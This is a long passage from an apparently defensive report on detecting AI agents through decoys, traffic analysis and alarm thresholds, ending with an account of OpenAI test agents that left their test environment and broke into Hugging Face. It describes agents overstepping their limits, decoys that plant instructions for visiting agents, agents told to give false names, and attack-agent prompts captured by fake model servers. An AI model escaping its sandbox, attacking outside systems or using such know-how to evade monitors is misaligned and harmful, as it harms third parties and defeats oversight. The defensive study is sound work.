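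Style matters more when an agent hides its name, because it can still provide useful evidence of the agent's identity. The researchers told agents on six of the models to give a false name, and the agents did so in 92% of runs. The accuracy of the declared names fell from 95% to 8%, but that of style fell only from 81% to 77%. Both style figures are higher than those in the table, partly because this test used fewer models and a familiar task.

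The combined method did badly at first because it accepted any plausible name. Its accuracy recovered to 79% once it accepted only the names of the 15 models whose writing it had on file. However, all three false names in the test belonged to other models. An agent that used the name of one of the 15 would pass this check, so comparing the declared name with the writing style every time would be safer. The agents were also told to hide only their names, so the test doesn't show what would happen if they tried to change how they write.

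Identifying the harness requires other evidence, because the harness has little effect on the writing. Another decoy delays its answer to a request by 150 seconds and records what happens. Some harnesses cut off a slow command after a fixed time, some let the model continue with other work, and others wait. The system used this and similar differences to identify which of four harnesses was running, and was correct in 92% of runs. The published percentages correspond to 66 of 72 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 96%.

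Every visitor in these experiments was an AI agent, so the results don't show how well the decoys separate agents from people. A simple script can't write a convincing risk assessment, but a person can, with or without a chatbot's help. A defender would still need timing or other evidence to tell agents from people.

In a smaller comparison, agents revealed which model they really were in 14 of 15 runs when the MCP server asked for a name, but in none of 30 runs when a similar server used planted instructions. The agents sent something in response to the planted text 27 times, so this older method may still expose the presence of an AI. But they all recognised the text as an attempt to manipulate them, and in 12 of the 21 runs that the researchers could assess, they then called the server a trap.

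All of this evidence comes from application records, meaning the requests and documents that the decoy receives and can read. Pasquini and colleagues left raw packets to later work because a fair test would need agents on many different machines in many places. A sensor at a company's gateway can't read the documents inside an encrypted connection, so the accuracy figures don't apply to it.

### Decoys that pose as AI models

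A decoy can also imitate a model. Some attackers look for AI services left open to the internet and use them without paying. If such an attacker's harness connects to a decoy, the harness sends a normal model call with its full instructions and list of tools. The defender can then read the text that encryption would hide from a network monitor.

The security company Symantec captured an attack agent's instructions in this way in the summer of 2026. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) quotes Symantec researchers Priti More and Susmit Yenkar, who describe a model that "plans and drives the attack" instead of just answering questions. The captured request defined about 74 tools. Its instructions told the model to find new targets, break into websites, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency.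 They allowed the model to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

Those are the operators' instructions, and Symantec didn't observe the agent carrying them out. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026), the decoy didn't run any of the attacker's tools. The design limits the agent to 100,000 steps, but nobody has shown that it took that many.

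The decoy logged more than 127,000 external requests from tens of thousands of addresses before Symantec published its report on 21 October 2026. Most were searches for AI services, attempts to use stolen keys and probes for configuration files, all of which an ordinary script can send. The total is therefore a poor measure of the number of AI attackers. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec's report gives no count of attackers or victims.

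Other decoys have caught similar agents. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* reports that in March 2026 a single address sent one of its decoys a 140,000-character prompt. The prompt contained the instructions for Strix, a well-known penetration-testing agent, with a real website as its target. The agent was instructed never to use the name "Strix" in its requests, so the website's owner would have had to recognise it from its behaviour, but the name appeared in plain text in the prompt sent to the decoy.

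Sysdig (2026), another security company, has recorded attacks from both positions. In May 2026, it watched an agent break into an internal database but couldn't see the model's reasoning, because the model ran elsewhere. In June, an attacker's tool used an exposed model to make its decisions.

These decoys can be very cheap. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes one on a Raspberry Pi that appeared to run a powerful open model. A small script picked the most relevant reply from 500 stored answers by a real model.

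However, a fake model can also attract innocent users. SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* reports that someone had added such a decoy to a service offering "free" language models. The decoy then received a programmer's genuine coding session, including its history and file contents. The programmer's agent had probably attacked nobody, so contact with a decoy needs checking before anyone treats it as an attack.

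### Attacks that decoys miss

A decoy records only the traffic that reaches it. Malware on an employee's laptop can call a model for months without contacting a decoy, and an unapproved coding agent may never have a reason to contact one. Decoys inside the network help against intruders who explore it, but not against those who already have what they need or know which server to break into.

Attackers can also recognise decoys and leave. Bridges and colleagues cite a study in which researchers wrote 20 signatures for the default responses of open-source decoys and used them to find more than 19,000 decoys on the internet. Changing the default names, files and messages makes a decoy harder to recognise. AI agents can recognise decoys too. Pasquini and colleagues cite tests in which an attack agent called Rouxii correctly identified open-source decoys in 97% of cases when its prompt listed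 clues to look for, and in 19% when it did not.

The visitors that remain aren't a representative sample of attackers. Reworr and Volkov's decoys accepted only SSH connections, had names that suggested government systems, and appeared in search engines that hackers use. They warn that attackers of better-protected targets may use more sophisticated methods. Bridges and colleagues likewise find that decoys on the open internet receive mostly crude, automated attacks. A decoy can provide good evidence that a certain kind of attack exists, but its counts aren't a reliable estimate of attacks on a company's own network.

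### Labels for a traffic detector

Despite these gaps, decoys can supply examples of real attacks with some evidence of what was behind them, which are scarce in the recorded traffic used for training. A sensor in front of the decoy records the traffic, and the decoy's log shows what the visitor did. Software can match the two, as it does with network and endpoint records, and copy a label from the log to the flow.

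| Decoy's record | Label for the flow | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed planted text quickly | AI agent | Someone may have prepared the answer |
| Obeyed planted text slowly | None, or "person or slow agent" | Timing can't settle it |
| Ignored planted text | None | May be a script or a cautious agent |
| Sent a harness's instructions to a fake model | AI agent | May belong to a harmless user |
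| Researchers' own agent attacked the decoy | AI agent, with known model and harness | May differ from real attackers |

Labelling every visitor that ignores the planted text as a script can hide a detector's failure to catch agents that ignore it. Suppose 10 agents and a million scripts visit a decoy, and 5 of the agents ignore the text. Five wrong labels among a million would hardly affect training, but the detector would learn about agents only from those that respond to the text. A test with the same labels would count the other five as scripts, so it couldn't show that the detector misses them.

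A sensor can approximate some of the decoy's evidence from encrypted traffic. In an SSH session, it can measure the time between the last packet of the server's output and the first packet of the visitor's next command. A detector could learn agents' typical pauses from labelled sessions and look for them in traffic to real servers. Neither Reworr and Volkov nor Pasquini and colleagues tested this.

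The main obstacle is that three confirmed agents in more than 16 million attempts are far too few to train a classifier. Researchers can produce more examples by attacking their own decoys, as Pasquini and colleagues did with six runs for each pair of model and harness. They could sensibly train the classifier on these staged attacks and test it on the few real ones.

The examples of agents and scripts should come from the same decoy, just as agents and ordinary programs should run on the same machines in a lab recording. Otherwise the detector could learn to recognise the decoy instead of the agent, for example by the extra length that planted text adds to a greeting. The final test should use an ordinary server.

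Labels also apply only to the kind of traffic the decoy receives. An SSH decoy supplies examples of an agent's attacks, which could help protect a company's public servers, but it never receives the agent's model calls. A fake model receives model calls, so its records could help a company notice outsiders using a model it has left exposed. Only the requests are realistic, though, because the fake model's stored answers don't arrive at the same pace as a working model's.

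A source address alone is a poor label for training data. Palisade Research publishes the addresses of its suspected agents, and a company could search its own flow records for them. But the address behind the 58 requests to the decoy website was an exit of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, and many unrelated people share each exit. Labelling all traffic from that address "AI agent" would mislabel those people's ordinary browsing.

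## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the detector

A detector scores each flow or episode, and someone has to set the threshold at which a score raises an alarm. With a lower threshold, the detector catches more unauthorised programs but also raises more false alarms. A company can choose a starting threshold based on how many alarms its staff can examine in a day.

### From staff time to a threshold

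Suppose one analyst has five hours a day for these alarms and needs 15 minutes for each, to read the logs and perhaps call the agent's owner. That allows 20 alarms a day. If programs on the network run 5,000 episodes a day, the detector can flag at most 20 of them, or 0.4%.

The company can find the matching threshold without any labels. It scores two weeks of traffic, 70,000 episodes in all, and sets the threshold so that 280 of the scores exceed it. As long as the traffic stays similar, about 20 episodes a day will exceed it. This controls the workload, but it doesn't show how many of the 20 alarms will be correct.

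The number of false alarms a given false positive rate produces depends on how many decisions the detector makes. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) tests industrial plant detectors that make one decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day. A false positive rate of 0.1% then means about three false alarms a day, and 1% means about 29. A detector that judges single flows makes many more decisions. At the ANT dataset's average of 89 flows per episode, 5,000 episodes a day would contain about 445,000 flows, and a limit of 20 alarms a day would allow the detector to flag only 0.0045% of them. Grouping the alarms by episode or machine helps, because one odd episode may set off dozens of flow alarms.

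Some detectors use a simpler rule and set the threshold at the highest score in a sample of harmless traffic. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, point out that the sample size then determines the false positive rate. If a new harmless score comes from the same distribution as the N scores in the sample, each of the N + 1 scores is equally likely to be the highest. The new one therefore exceeds the threshold with probability

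1 / (N + 1)

If the threshold is the highest score in a sample of 999 harmless episodes, the false alarm rate is 0.1%, or about five false alarms a day in the example. With only 99 episodes, it is 1%, or about 50 a day. When Moon and colleagues reduced the sample used to set one trained detector's threshold, leaving its test scores unchanged, the median number of false positives rose from 2 to 464. If the threshold is the k-th highest of N scores, the rate is k / (N + 1), so the company can choose the rate by choosing k.

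A fixed limit on alarms also becomes harder to meet as a company grows. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated the logs of a large technology company and measured the share of attacks that detectors found while raising no more than ten false alarms a day. With ten times as many machines and people, that share fell by half. Canale also tested a signature detector, which found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, it found 1%.

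### Bayes' rule and the base rate

The precision of a detector depends on three numbers: the base rate π, the recall r and the false positive rate f. By Bayes' rule,

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Stefan Axelsson applied this rule to intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small office whose computers record 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it raises about two correct alarms and one false alarm a day, a precision of 66%. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, the office's one security officer, who also has other duties, gets about 100 false alarms a day along with the two correct ones, and precision falls to 2%.

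Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector more than missed attacks do. In his example, lowering recall from 100% to 70% reduces precision only from 66% to 58%. He also cited studies of operators in power stations and factories, which suggest that most people stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. Nobody had run such studies with intrusion detectors at the time. His figure of two intrusions a day was also a guess.

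The same calculation works for the agent detectors that Li and colleagues tested. Deep Fingerprinting flagged 17 of 20 malicious episodes and 2 of 189 benign ones, so r is 0.85 and f is about 1.06%. Suppose that 1 episode in 1,000 is malicious on a real network. Among 100,000 episodes:

| | Episodes | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 85 |
| Benign | 99,900 | about 1,057 |

Only 85 of the 1,142 alarms are correct, a precision of about 7%. At 5,000 episodes a day, the analyst would get about 57 alarms, nearly three times as many as one person can examine, and about four of them would be correct.

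For a precision of 50%, the number of false alarms has to equal the number of correct ones, so

f = πr / (1 − π) = 0.001 × 0.85 / 0.999 ≈ 0.085%

That is about one-twelfth of the measured rate. Raising the threshold would lower f, but it would also lower r, and the published figures don't show by how much.

The result depends heavily on the assumed base rate of 1 in 1,000. The table shows the result for other base rates, with the same recall and false positive rate.

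| Share of episodes that are of the kind sought | Precision | False positive rate needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 81% | 4.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 0.86% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 0.085% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 0.0085% |

In a company where many developers use unapproved coding agents, these may be close to the top of this table. An approved agent that attacks another machine is probably near or below the bottom. A detector that works well for the first could be useless for the second, so a company should calculate the detector's precision separately for each kind of program.

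The choice of threshold can matter more than the choice of model. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) allowed a detector a false positive rate of up to 1% and calculated that its precision would be 14% if 1 flow in 1,000 belonged to an attack. At 340 decisions a second, the detector would raise about 7,400 false alarms an hour. A limit of 0.1% reduced that to 313 an hour, and the detector still missed only 0.11% of attacks. However, DDoS attacks are floods of traffic, which are easy to recognise. A stricter threshold would probably reduce recall far more for an agent that does ordinary-looking work.

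Figures from a security team suggest that low base rates are still a problem. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a study of a security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of them, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, were true attacks. Another 27% were attempted attacks that didn't succeed, and 49% correctly matched activity that had a business reason.

That 49% matters in a search for AI programs because a detector may correctly recognise a coding agent that a manager approved last week. The detector made no error about the traffic, but the analyst still spent 15 minutes on the alarm. It makes sense to report two precision figures, one for alarms raised by any AI program and one for alarms raised by an unauthorised one.

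### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a detector because most episodes are benign. A detector that never raises an alarm is 90.4% accurate on the ANT test set. At the more realistic base rate in the example, it misses all 100 malicious episodes out of 100,000 and is still 99.9% accurate. Deep Fingerprinting misses only 15 of them, but it also raises 1,057 false alarms, so its accuracy is lower, at 98.9%.

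Curves that plot recall against the false positive rate can also be misleading. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with one attack for every 100 harmless cases. The detector catches 99% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, so its curve looks excellent, but it raises about 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones. The paper recommends reporting precision and recall, and describing false positives in terms of the work they cause.

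### How many harmless episodes a test needs

Two false alarms in 189 episodes are too few to measure the false positive rate precisely. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13% to 3.8%. In the example with 100,000 episodes, that range means about 130 to 3,770 false alarms, and a precision from 40% down to 2%. The recall is also uncertain, because it was measured on only 20 malicious episodes.

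Even if the detector had raised no false alarms on the 189 benign episodes, the test would not have shown that its false-alarm rate was below the 0.085% needed for a precision of 50%. By the rule of thumb used earlier for tests without errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3/189, or 1.6%, almost twenty times that limit. Showing that the rate is below the limit would take about 3,500 benign episodes with no false alarms, or about 5,600 with one.

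A detector that is only slightly better than required would probably fail such a test. Even a detector whose true false alarm rate was half the limit would have a 78% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 3,500 episodes. The company should therefore plan for a much larger test, so that a few false alarms don't decide the result.

These intervals also assume that the harmless episodes are independent and resemble the company's own. A script that runs every night for two weeks adds 14 episodes to the test, but they aren't independent because they all come from the same program. The harmless episodes in ANT all came from agents, so they can't show how often the detector would flag a backup or a software update.

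### Combining evidence

Requiring more than one sign before raising an alarm can increase precision. If 1 episode in 1,000 is malicious, the odds are 1 to 999. An alarm multiplies these odds by r/f, which is about 80 for Deep Fingerprinting, giving 80 to 999, or a 7% probability that the episode is malicious. A second, independent alarm multiplies the odds by 80 again, to about 6,450 to 999, or 87%.

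For example, a company could alert its analyst only when the detector flags two episodes in a row from the same agent. Suppose that both episodes in a pair are either malicious or harmless. With independent errors, the detector would flag both harmless episodes with probability f², or about 1 in 9,000. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability is

f² + ρf(1 − f)

The same formula with r in place of f gives the recall. The table shows the results for 100,000 pairs, 100 of them malicious, with the same correlation for both kinds of error.

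| Correlation ρ | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 11 | 87% |
| 0.2 | 75 | 220 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 79 | 534 | 13% |
| 1 | 85 | 1,057 | 7% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 removes most of the gain. Some correlation is likely because the cause of the first false alarm often recurs. For example, a nightly script that resembles an attack on Monday will probably resemble one on Tuesday.

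Several classifiers that use the same traffic can all fail for the same reason. Four of Li and colleagues' methods found only the attacks on the web shop, so a vote among those four would miss all the other misuse. Evidence from different sources is more likely to be independent. Suppose packet timing suggests a model call, endpoint records show that an unknown program made it, and the inventory has no entry for that program. A single harmless cause is less likely to explain all three.

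Canale's simulation shows how a system can combine many weak signs. Each user, device or program has a risk score R between 0 and 1, and a new signal with weight w changes it to

1 − (1 − R)(1 − w)

The system raises an alarm when the risk reaches 0.7 and at least two signals agree. Two signals with a weight of 0.5 each raise the risk from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75. Signals from rules that fire often get less weight. For example, a signal with a score of 0.8 from a rule that fires 30 times a day has a weight of only 0.2. The risk halves every six hours, so a signal from a day earlier adds little to the current risk.

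The version that worked best on attacks spread over several systems takes each signal about a user or machine and also adds 40% of its weight to any others linked to that user or machine. With at most ten false positives a day, this raised recall for such attacks from 62% to 81%, using the same signals. But the simulation had complete logs and reliable links between them, and Canale calls its positive results best cases. On a real login log without those links, his systems found the activity of authorised test attackers only once within the false-positive limit.

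Waiting for more evidence also delays the alarm. A rule that requires two flagged episodes raises it too late if an agent does its damage in the first. A company could keep this rule for minor signs but raise an alarm immediately for a rare, serious one, such as a connection to a decoy server.

### Common errors in published tests

Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on machine learning for security from the field's top four conferences over ten years. They looked for ten common errors and found at least three in every paper. Unrepresentative data affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and 73% used information in training that wouldn't be available in practice. More than half used unsuitable performance measures, tested only in a laboratory, or gave too little attention to attackers who try to defeat the detector.

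Another of the ten errors is failing to compare a detector with a simple method. Arp and colleagues demonstrated the problem using Kitsune, the detector that learns from live traffic, and its recording of the Mirai botnet. They built a simpler detector that only counted packets in ten-second windows and flagged unusually high or low counts. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 99.6% of the malicious packets, while Kitsune caught 88.2%. The attack was so obvious that testing on this recording couldn't show whether Kitsune's neural networks were worth using. An agent detector could fairly be compared with a short rule that flags every connection to a known model service from a machine with no approved agent.

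Later work finds similar errors. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) checked 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 on language models and security for nine errors, some of them specific to language models. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the errors found. The two reviews checked for different errors, so comparing them doesn't show whether the field improved. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites a survey of 91 studies that attributes near-perfect accuracy to class imbalance and biased testing.

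Moon and colleagues inspected the code of nine detectors that look for attacks in records of programs and files. Four of them used the labels of the test data to choose a threshold or a version of the model. In an experiment with one family of detectors, removing this advantage lowered a summary score, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.16 to 0.33. The detectors' ranking did not change, so a flawed test can sometimes be used to pick the better detector even when its scores are much too high.

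They also found that the detector ThreaTrace had a reported precision of 93.8% on one dataset, although only 7 of its 994 alarms were about items labelled as part of the attack. The scoring method gave credit for labelled items up to two steps away from an alarm, and ignored false alarms that were equally close to a labelled item. An analyst would have to examine all 994 alarms, so a company should ask a vendor how many alarms the detector raised and how many were correct.

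### A test plan

A company can avoid most of these errors in its own test by measuring false alarms on live traffic and recall with staged exercises. The company should write down the threshold and what counts as a correct alarm before the test starts.

To set the threshold, the detector first runs for two weeks without blocking anything or notifying employees. It then runs the same way for another two weeks with the threshold fixed, and an analyst examines every alarm. Suppose 70,000 episodes produce 280 alarms, of which 220 are false. The false positive rate is then 0.31%, with a 95% interval of about 0.27% to 0.36% if the episodes are independent. The analyst should also count how many different programs and machines caused the false alarms, to check how far repeated programs distort this figure. The second two weeks should include a busy period, such as the end of a month.

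Live traffic is a poor way to measure recall, because nobody knows what the detector missed. In the example with 100,000 episodes, Deep Fingerprinting leaves nearly 99,000 unflagged, 15 of them malicious. An analyst who checked 1,000 of the unflagged episodes at random would have about a one-in-seven chance of finding any of the 15.

Authorised exercises solve this problem. Testers run real agents on ordinary employee laptops, during working hours and alongside normal traffic, but with invented data and test servers as targets. Each exercise needs a harmless counterpart that the detector could easily mistake for it:

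| Exercise | Harmless counterpart |
|---|---|
| Unapproved coding agent | A behavioural twin that calls a package index instead of a model |
| Approved agent that contacts a server outside its task | The same agent on a newly approved project |
| Home-made agent that uses a private relay | A script that sends documents to a translation service |
| Outside attacker's agent on a test website | A scripted browser test and an approved vulnerability scan |
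| Training job spread over several machines | A nightly backup or a large database copy |

The company should report false alarms on these counterparts separately from those on live traffic, because the counterparts are deliberately difficult and their share of the test doesn't reflect how common they are in the office. Canale labels such cases in his simulation, including backups and emergency repairs, so that he can trace every false alarm to a cause. Similar labels would let the company tell whether it needs a better model or only a new entry in its inventory.

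Testers should also use endpoint records to label each connection, instead of labelling all the laptop's traffic "AI program". In *Where Do Flow Labels Come From?*, Huang and Yang (2026) examined public datasets of encrypted traffic in which every flow from a session has the session's label. Many flows with different labels looked the same, so any classifier limited to the packet features they examined could reach a balanced accuracy of at most 56% to 76%, depending on the dataset.

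Evaluators should report recall separately for each type of exercise, because an average can hide a complete failure. If a detector catches all 20 unapproved coding agents and none of 20 agents that use a relay, its overall recall is 50%, which doesn't show that it missed every agent using a relay. Recall is also uncertain when there are few test cases. Catching 20 out of 20 gives a 95% interval of 83% to 100%, while catching 3 out of 3 gives 29% to 100%. The rarest attack in Parkar and colleagues' study had only three test cases.

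Testers should also record how long detection takes, both from the agent's first model call and from its first unauthorised action. If the detector catches half the agents after five minutes and never catches the rest, an average of five minutes is misleading because it leaves out the missed cases. Testers should instead report the share of all agents caught within five minutes, within an hour and by the end of the episode. A detector that scores only complete episodes will do badly on this measure, even if its recall is high.

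The company should repeat the exercises after each major release of an agent it wants to detect, and after any change to the detector or its threshold. Testers need to record the exact versions of the model and the harness, since Evertz and colleagues warn that one model name can refer to several versions. A few repeated runs will reveal only large changes. If the detector catches 18 of 20 agents before an update and 14 of 20 after it, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. Testers should run more exercises before concluding that the update caused the drop.

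A program that can alter its own traffic can lower these figures, so testing the detector on programs that do not alter their traffic to evade it gives an upper bound on its performance.

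## Acting on an alarm, and what the incidents of 2026 show

An alarm from a network sensor usually gives an address, a destination, a time and a score. To act on it sensibly, responders also need to know which program made the connection, who runs it and whether it had permission. In the best-documented incident of 2026, several alarms came early enough to be useful, but people misjudged them or responded late.

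### From an alarm to a decision

Take an alarm about a connection at 14:20, in which the address 10.0.0.5 sent 40 megabytes to a server that nobody in the office had used before. An analyst could investigate it in this order:

1. **Find the machine.** Laptops often change addresses, so the analyst looks up which one had 10.0.0.5 at 14:20.
2. **Find the process.** An endpoint record with the same five-tuple and start time shows that a Python process opened the connection.
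3. **Find the agent and the user.** The chain of parent processes shows that a coding agent started Python. The login record shows whose session it was.
4. **Check the inventory.** The agent's entry covers this laptop and this user, but it doesn't allow uploads to outside sites.
5. **Look at what came before and after.** The agent's log shows what it read just before the upload. Later flow records show whether the laptop went on to contact other machines, and login records show whether the same account appeared somewhere else.
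6. **Respond.** The analyst chooses how far to interrupt the agent, and saves the records before anything deletes them.

Software can complete the first four steps before a person opens the alarm, if the clocks are synchronised and the logs still exist. If this cut the work on each alarm from 15 minutes to 5, the analyst in the previous section could examine 60 alarms a day instead of 20.

The possible responses differ mainly in how much harmless work they interrupt:

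| Response | What happens | Cost if the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The system keeps the records for later | Almost none |
| Notify | The agent's user or owner gets a question about the connection | A few minutes, though the message also warns anyone who meant harm |
| Slow | The network limits the agent's requests or uploads | The work takes longer |
| Block | The firewall refuses one destination | One task may fail |
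| Pause | The agent's process stops and its keys stop working | Unfinished work, some of it possibly lost |
| Isolate | Only the security team can reach the machine | The user can't work, and if the machine is a server, neither can anyone who depends on it |

Stopping the process may not be enough, because an agent can leave working accounts behind. After the incident at OpenAI described below, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created.

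Some commercial products use responses from the middle of this range. Darktrace, a company that sells anomaly detectors, describes an automatic mode that blocks certain connections and otherwise restricts a device to its usual activity. Darktrace also reports that during attacks on Apple computers in spring 2026, its software cut the affected machines' outbound connections while the investigation continued. Both accounts describe real attacks, so they don't show how often the software would interrupt harmless work.

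### When to block automatically

An automatic block acts within seconds, while a person may need 15 minutes or a whole weekend. Let p be the probability that an alarm is correct, W the cost of a wrong block, and D the extra damage done while the company waits for a person to decide. Blocking automatically costs less on average when pD > (1 − p)W, which is the same as

p > W / (W + D)

In practice, W and D are guesses, but the formula shows how much the choice of response matters. If wrongly pausing a coding agent wastes $50 of a developer's time, and letting a malicious one continue does $5,000 of damage on average, an automatic pause makes sense whenever p is above 1%. If the response is to isolate a server that takes customers' orders, a mistake might cost $50,000. With the same D, the alarm would have to be correct 91% of the time.

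In the previous section, Deep Fingerprinting had a precision of about 7% and raised 57 alarms a day, about four of them correct. By these figures, it could pause agents automatically but shouldn't isolate the server. The 53 wrong pauses would cost $2,650 a day, and the four correct ones would prevent $20,000 of damage. The wrong pauses would probably cost more than that, though, because developers whose approved agent stops several times a week may switch to one that nobody monitors.

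The speed of an attack affects D. On the busiest day of the attack on Hugging Face, the agents took 7,677 recorded actions, or about 80 every 15 minutes. A person who approves each block separately can't keep up with that rate. Most attempts failed, so the number of actions exaggerates the damage.

An automatic response is easiest to justify when the company can undo it quickly, it affects one agent or connection, and a person reviews it soon afterwards. Contact with a decoy server, or use of an internal machine's key from outside the company, warrants a stronger response than an anomaly score does, because few harmless programs do either. Servers that many people depend on should have their own rules, because otherwise an attacker could shut one down by making it look compromised.

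A company can also make a pause the default when nobody has reached a decision, as OpenAI did after the incident. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity, and it pages them at any hour for the most severe alarms. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that such an alarm is false. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

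### OpenAI's alarms before and after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for material that would help them solve the test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists three alarms inside its own network:

| Date | Signal | What responders found | What they did |
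|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for open services | Agents in a hacking test were using an internal software server to exchange messages and reach other systems | Advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | The same software server had stopped working under the agents' activity | An unauthorised account and signs that someone had gained administrator control | Took the server offline that day; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
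| 19 July | Unusual requests to services that manage accounts and permissions | A link to the same kind of test | Began to stop the tests five and a half hours later |

The port sweep is the clearest case of network behaviour revealing the agents, although endpoint software can also record a sweep. It happened two weeks before the agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems. Responders traced it to the right test and correctly worked out what the agents were doing, but then let the test continue.

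OpenAI had approved these agents and was testing how well they could hack, so a port sweep may have looked like part of the test. This is a harmful case of the authorisation problem described earlier in the report. With a written list of the machines the test was allowed to contact, the on-call staff could have checked the activity against the list, which is more reliable than judging whether it looked normal for a hacking test.

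An even earlier sign came around 26 May, when an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand how significant the messages were when responders repaired the software server in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) treats the case as a failure of response more than of detection. The evidence supports that reading for June and July.

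All three alarms came at a weekend. The one on 19 July went off at 12:03 UTC, about five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. By 14:43 the agents had stolen keys that they used to read 956 stored secrets, and by 15:59 they had full control of one of the machines that the software server ran on. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Under the new limits, which allow 30 minutes to notify staff and 30 to decide, the tests would have paused by about 13:03, before the agents stole the keys.

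The same limits might not have helped on 27 June. The port sweep was real, so the alarm wasn't a false positive in the ordinary sense, but staff who believed the test allowed the sweep could still have dismissed it. The rule depends on a clear definition of a false positive.

OpenAI's alarms did not reveal that it had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out because Hugging Face had already cancelled these credentials in response to the break-in.

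According to OpenAI, the system it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is the company's own judgement, made after it knew what to look for. The method also works only for whoever runs the model, and Hugging Face had no access to the agents' reasoning during the attack.

### What Hugging Face could detect

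Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with discovering the attack, which showed up as a combination of signals in the company's security records. The company uses a language model to sort through these records. The model can do this much faster than a person. But an attacker can plant instructions in text that ends up in the records, so it is safer to let the model raise an alarm's priority than to let it close the alarm.

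Later accounts are more critical. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July. According to a summary by the Italian IT company noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security systems produced signals during the attack, but the alarms didn't get the priority they needed. Kaspersky likewise concludes in *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* that the software detected the attack but failed to get the staff's attention. These accounts can all be true if the software connected the signals but reported the result as non-urgent.

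The agents first obtained secret data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, 11 July. By 22:43 that evening they had administrator access to several groups of internal servers. Their last recorded action was at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut off their network access. The break-in lasted about 58 hours, mostly over the weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day.

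Network traffic contained several clues, including requests from the agents that Hugging Face's defences blocked over several days. According to Kaspersky, nobody followed these up because security software often files blocked attempts as routine information. Kaspersky recommends automatically raising the priority of such events when they become more frequent. It notes that legitimate work rarely causes hundreds of failed logins across four systems within ten minutes, and a rule can detect that pattern without machine learning.

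Kaspersky also reports that the agents used one key to register 181 devices on the internal network without setting off an alarm, but noze describes the 181 as devices the agents could reach. If Kaspersky's account is right, a simple limit on registrations per key would have caught this.

OpenNMS (2026), which makes network-monitoring software, goes too far in claiming of the attack that "every one of those steps was a network event." Reading a password file on a server the agents already controlled, for instance, needn't produce traffic that looks different from their other encrypted connections. Much of the agents' communication also went through well-known public services, which a list of suspicious addresses wouldn't include. OpenNMS adds, more convincingly, that monitoring is useful only if somebody has switched it on and pointed it at the right place.

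An agent that tries everything generates a lot of activity, which should make it easier to notice but harder to follow. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's explanation that the successful path was hidden among thousands of failed attempts. The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions and sorted them into roughly 6,280 groups. An analyst spending five hours a day on the review, at 15 minutes a group, would need about 314 working days. Hugging Face instead used language-model agents, which it says did in hours what would usually take days.

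Most of the evidence for this reconstruction didn't come from network traffic. According to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face found the agents' own logs on an outside service they had used, and matched them with records from its own platform. Flow records did show that the agents had not copied a large part of an internal database, according to noze. Without those records, a company might have had to assume that the agents had copied it.

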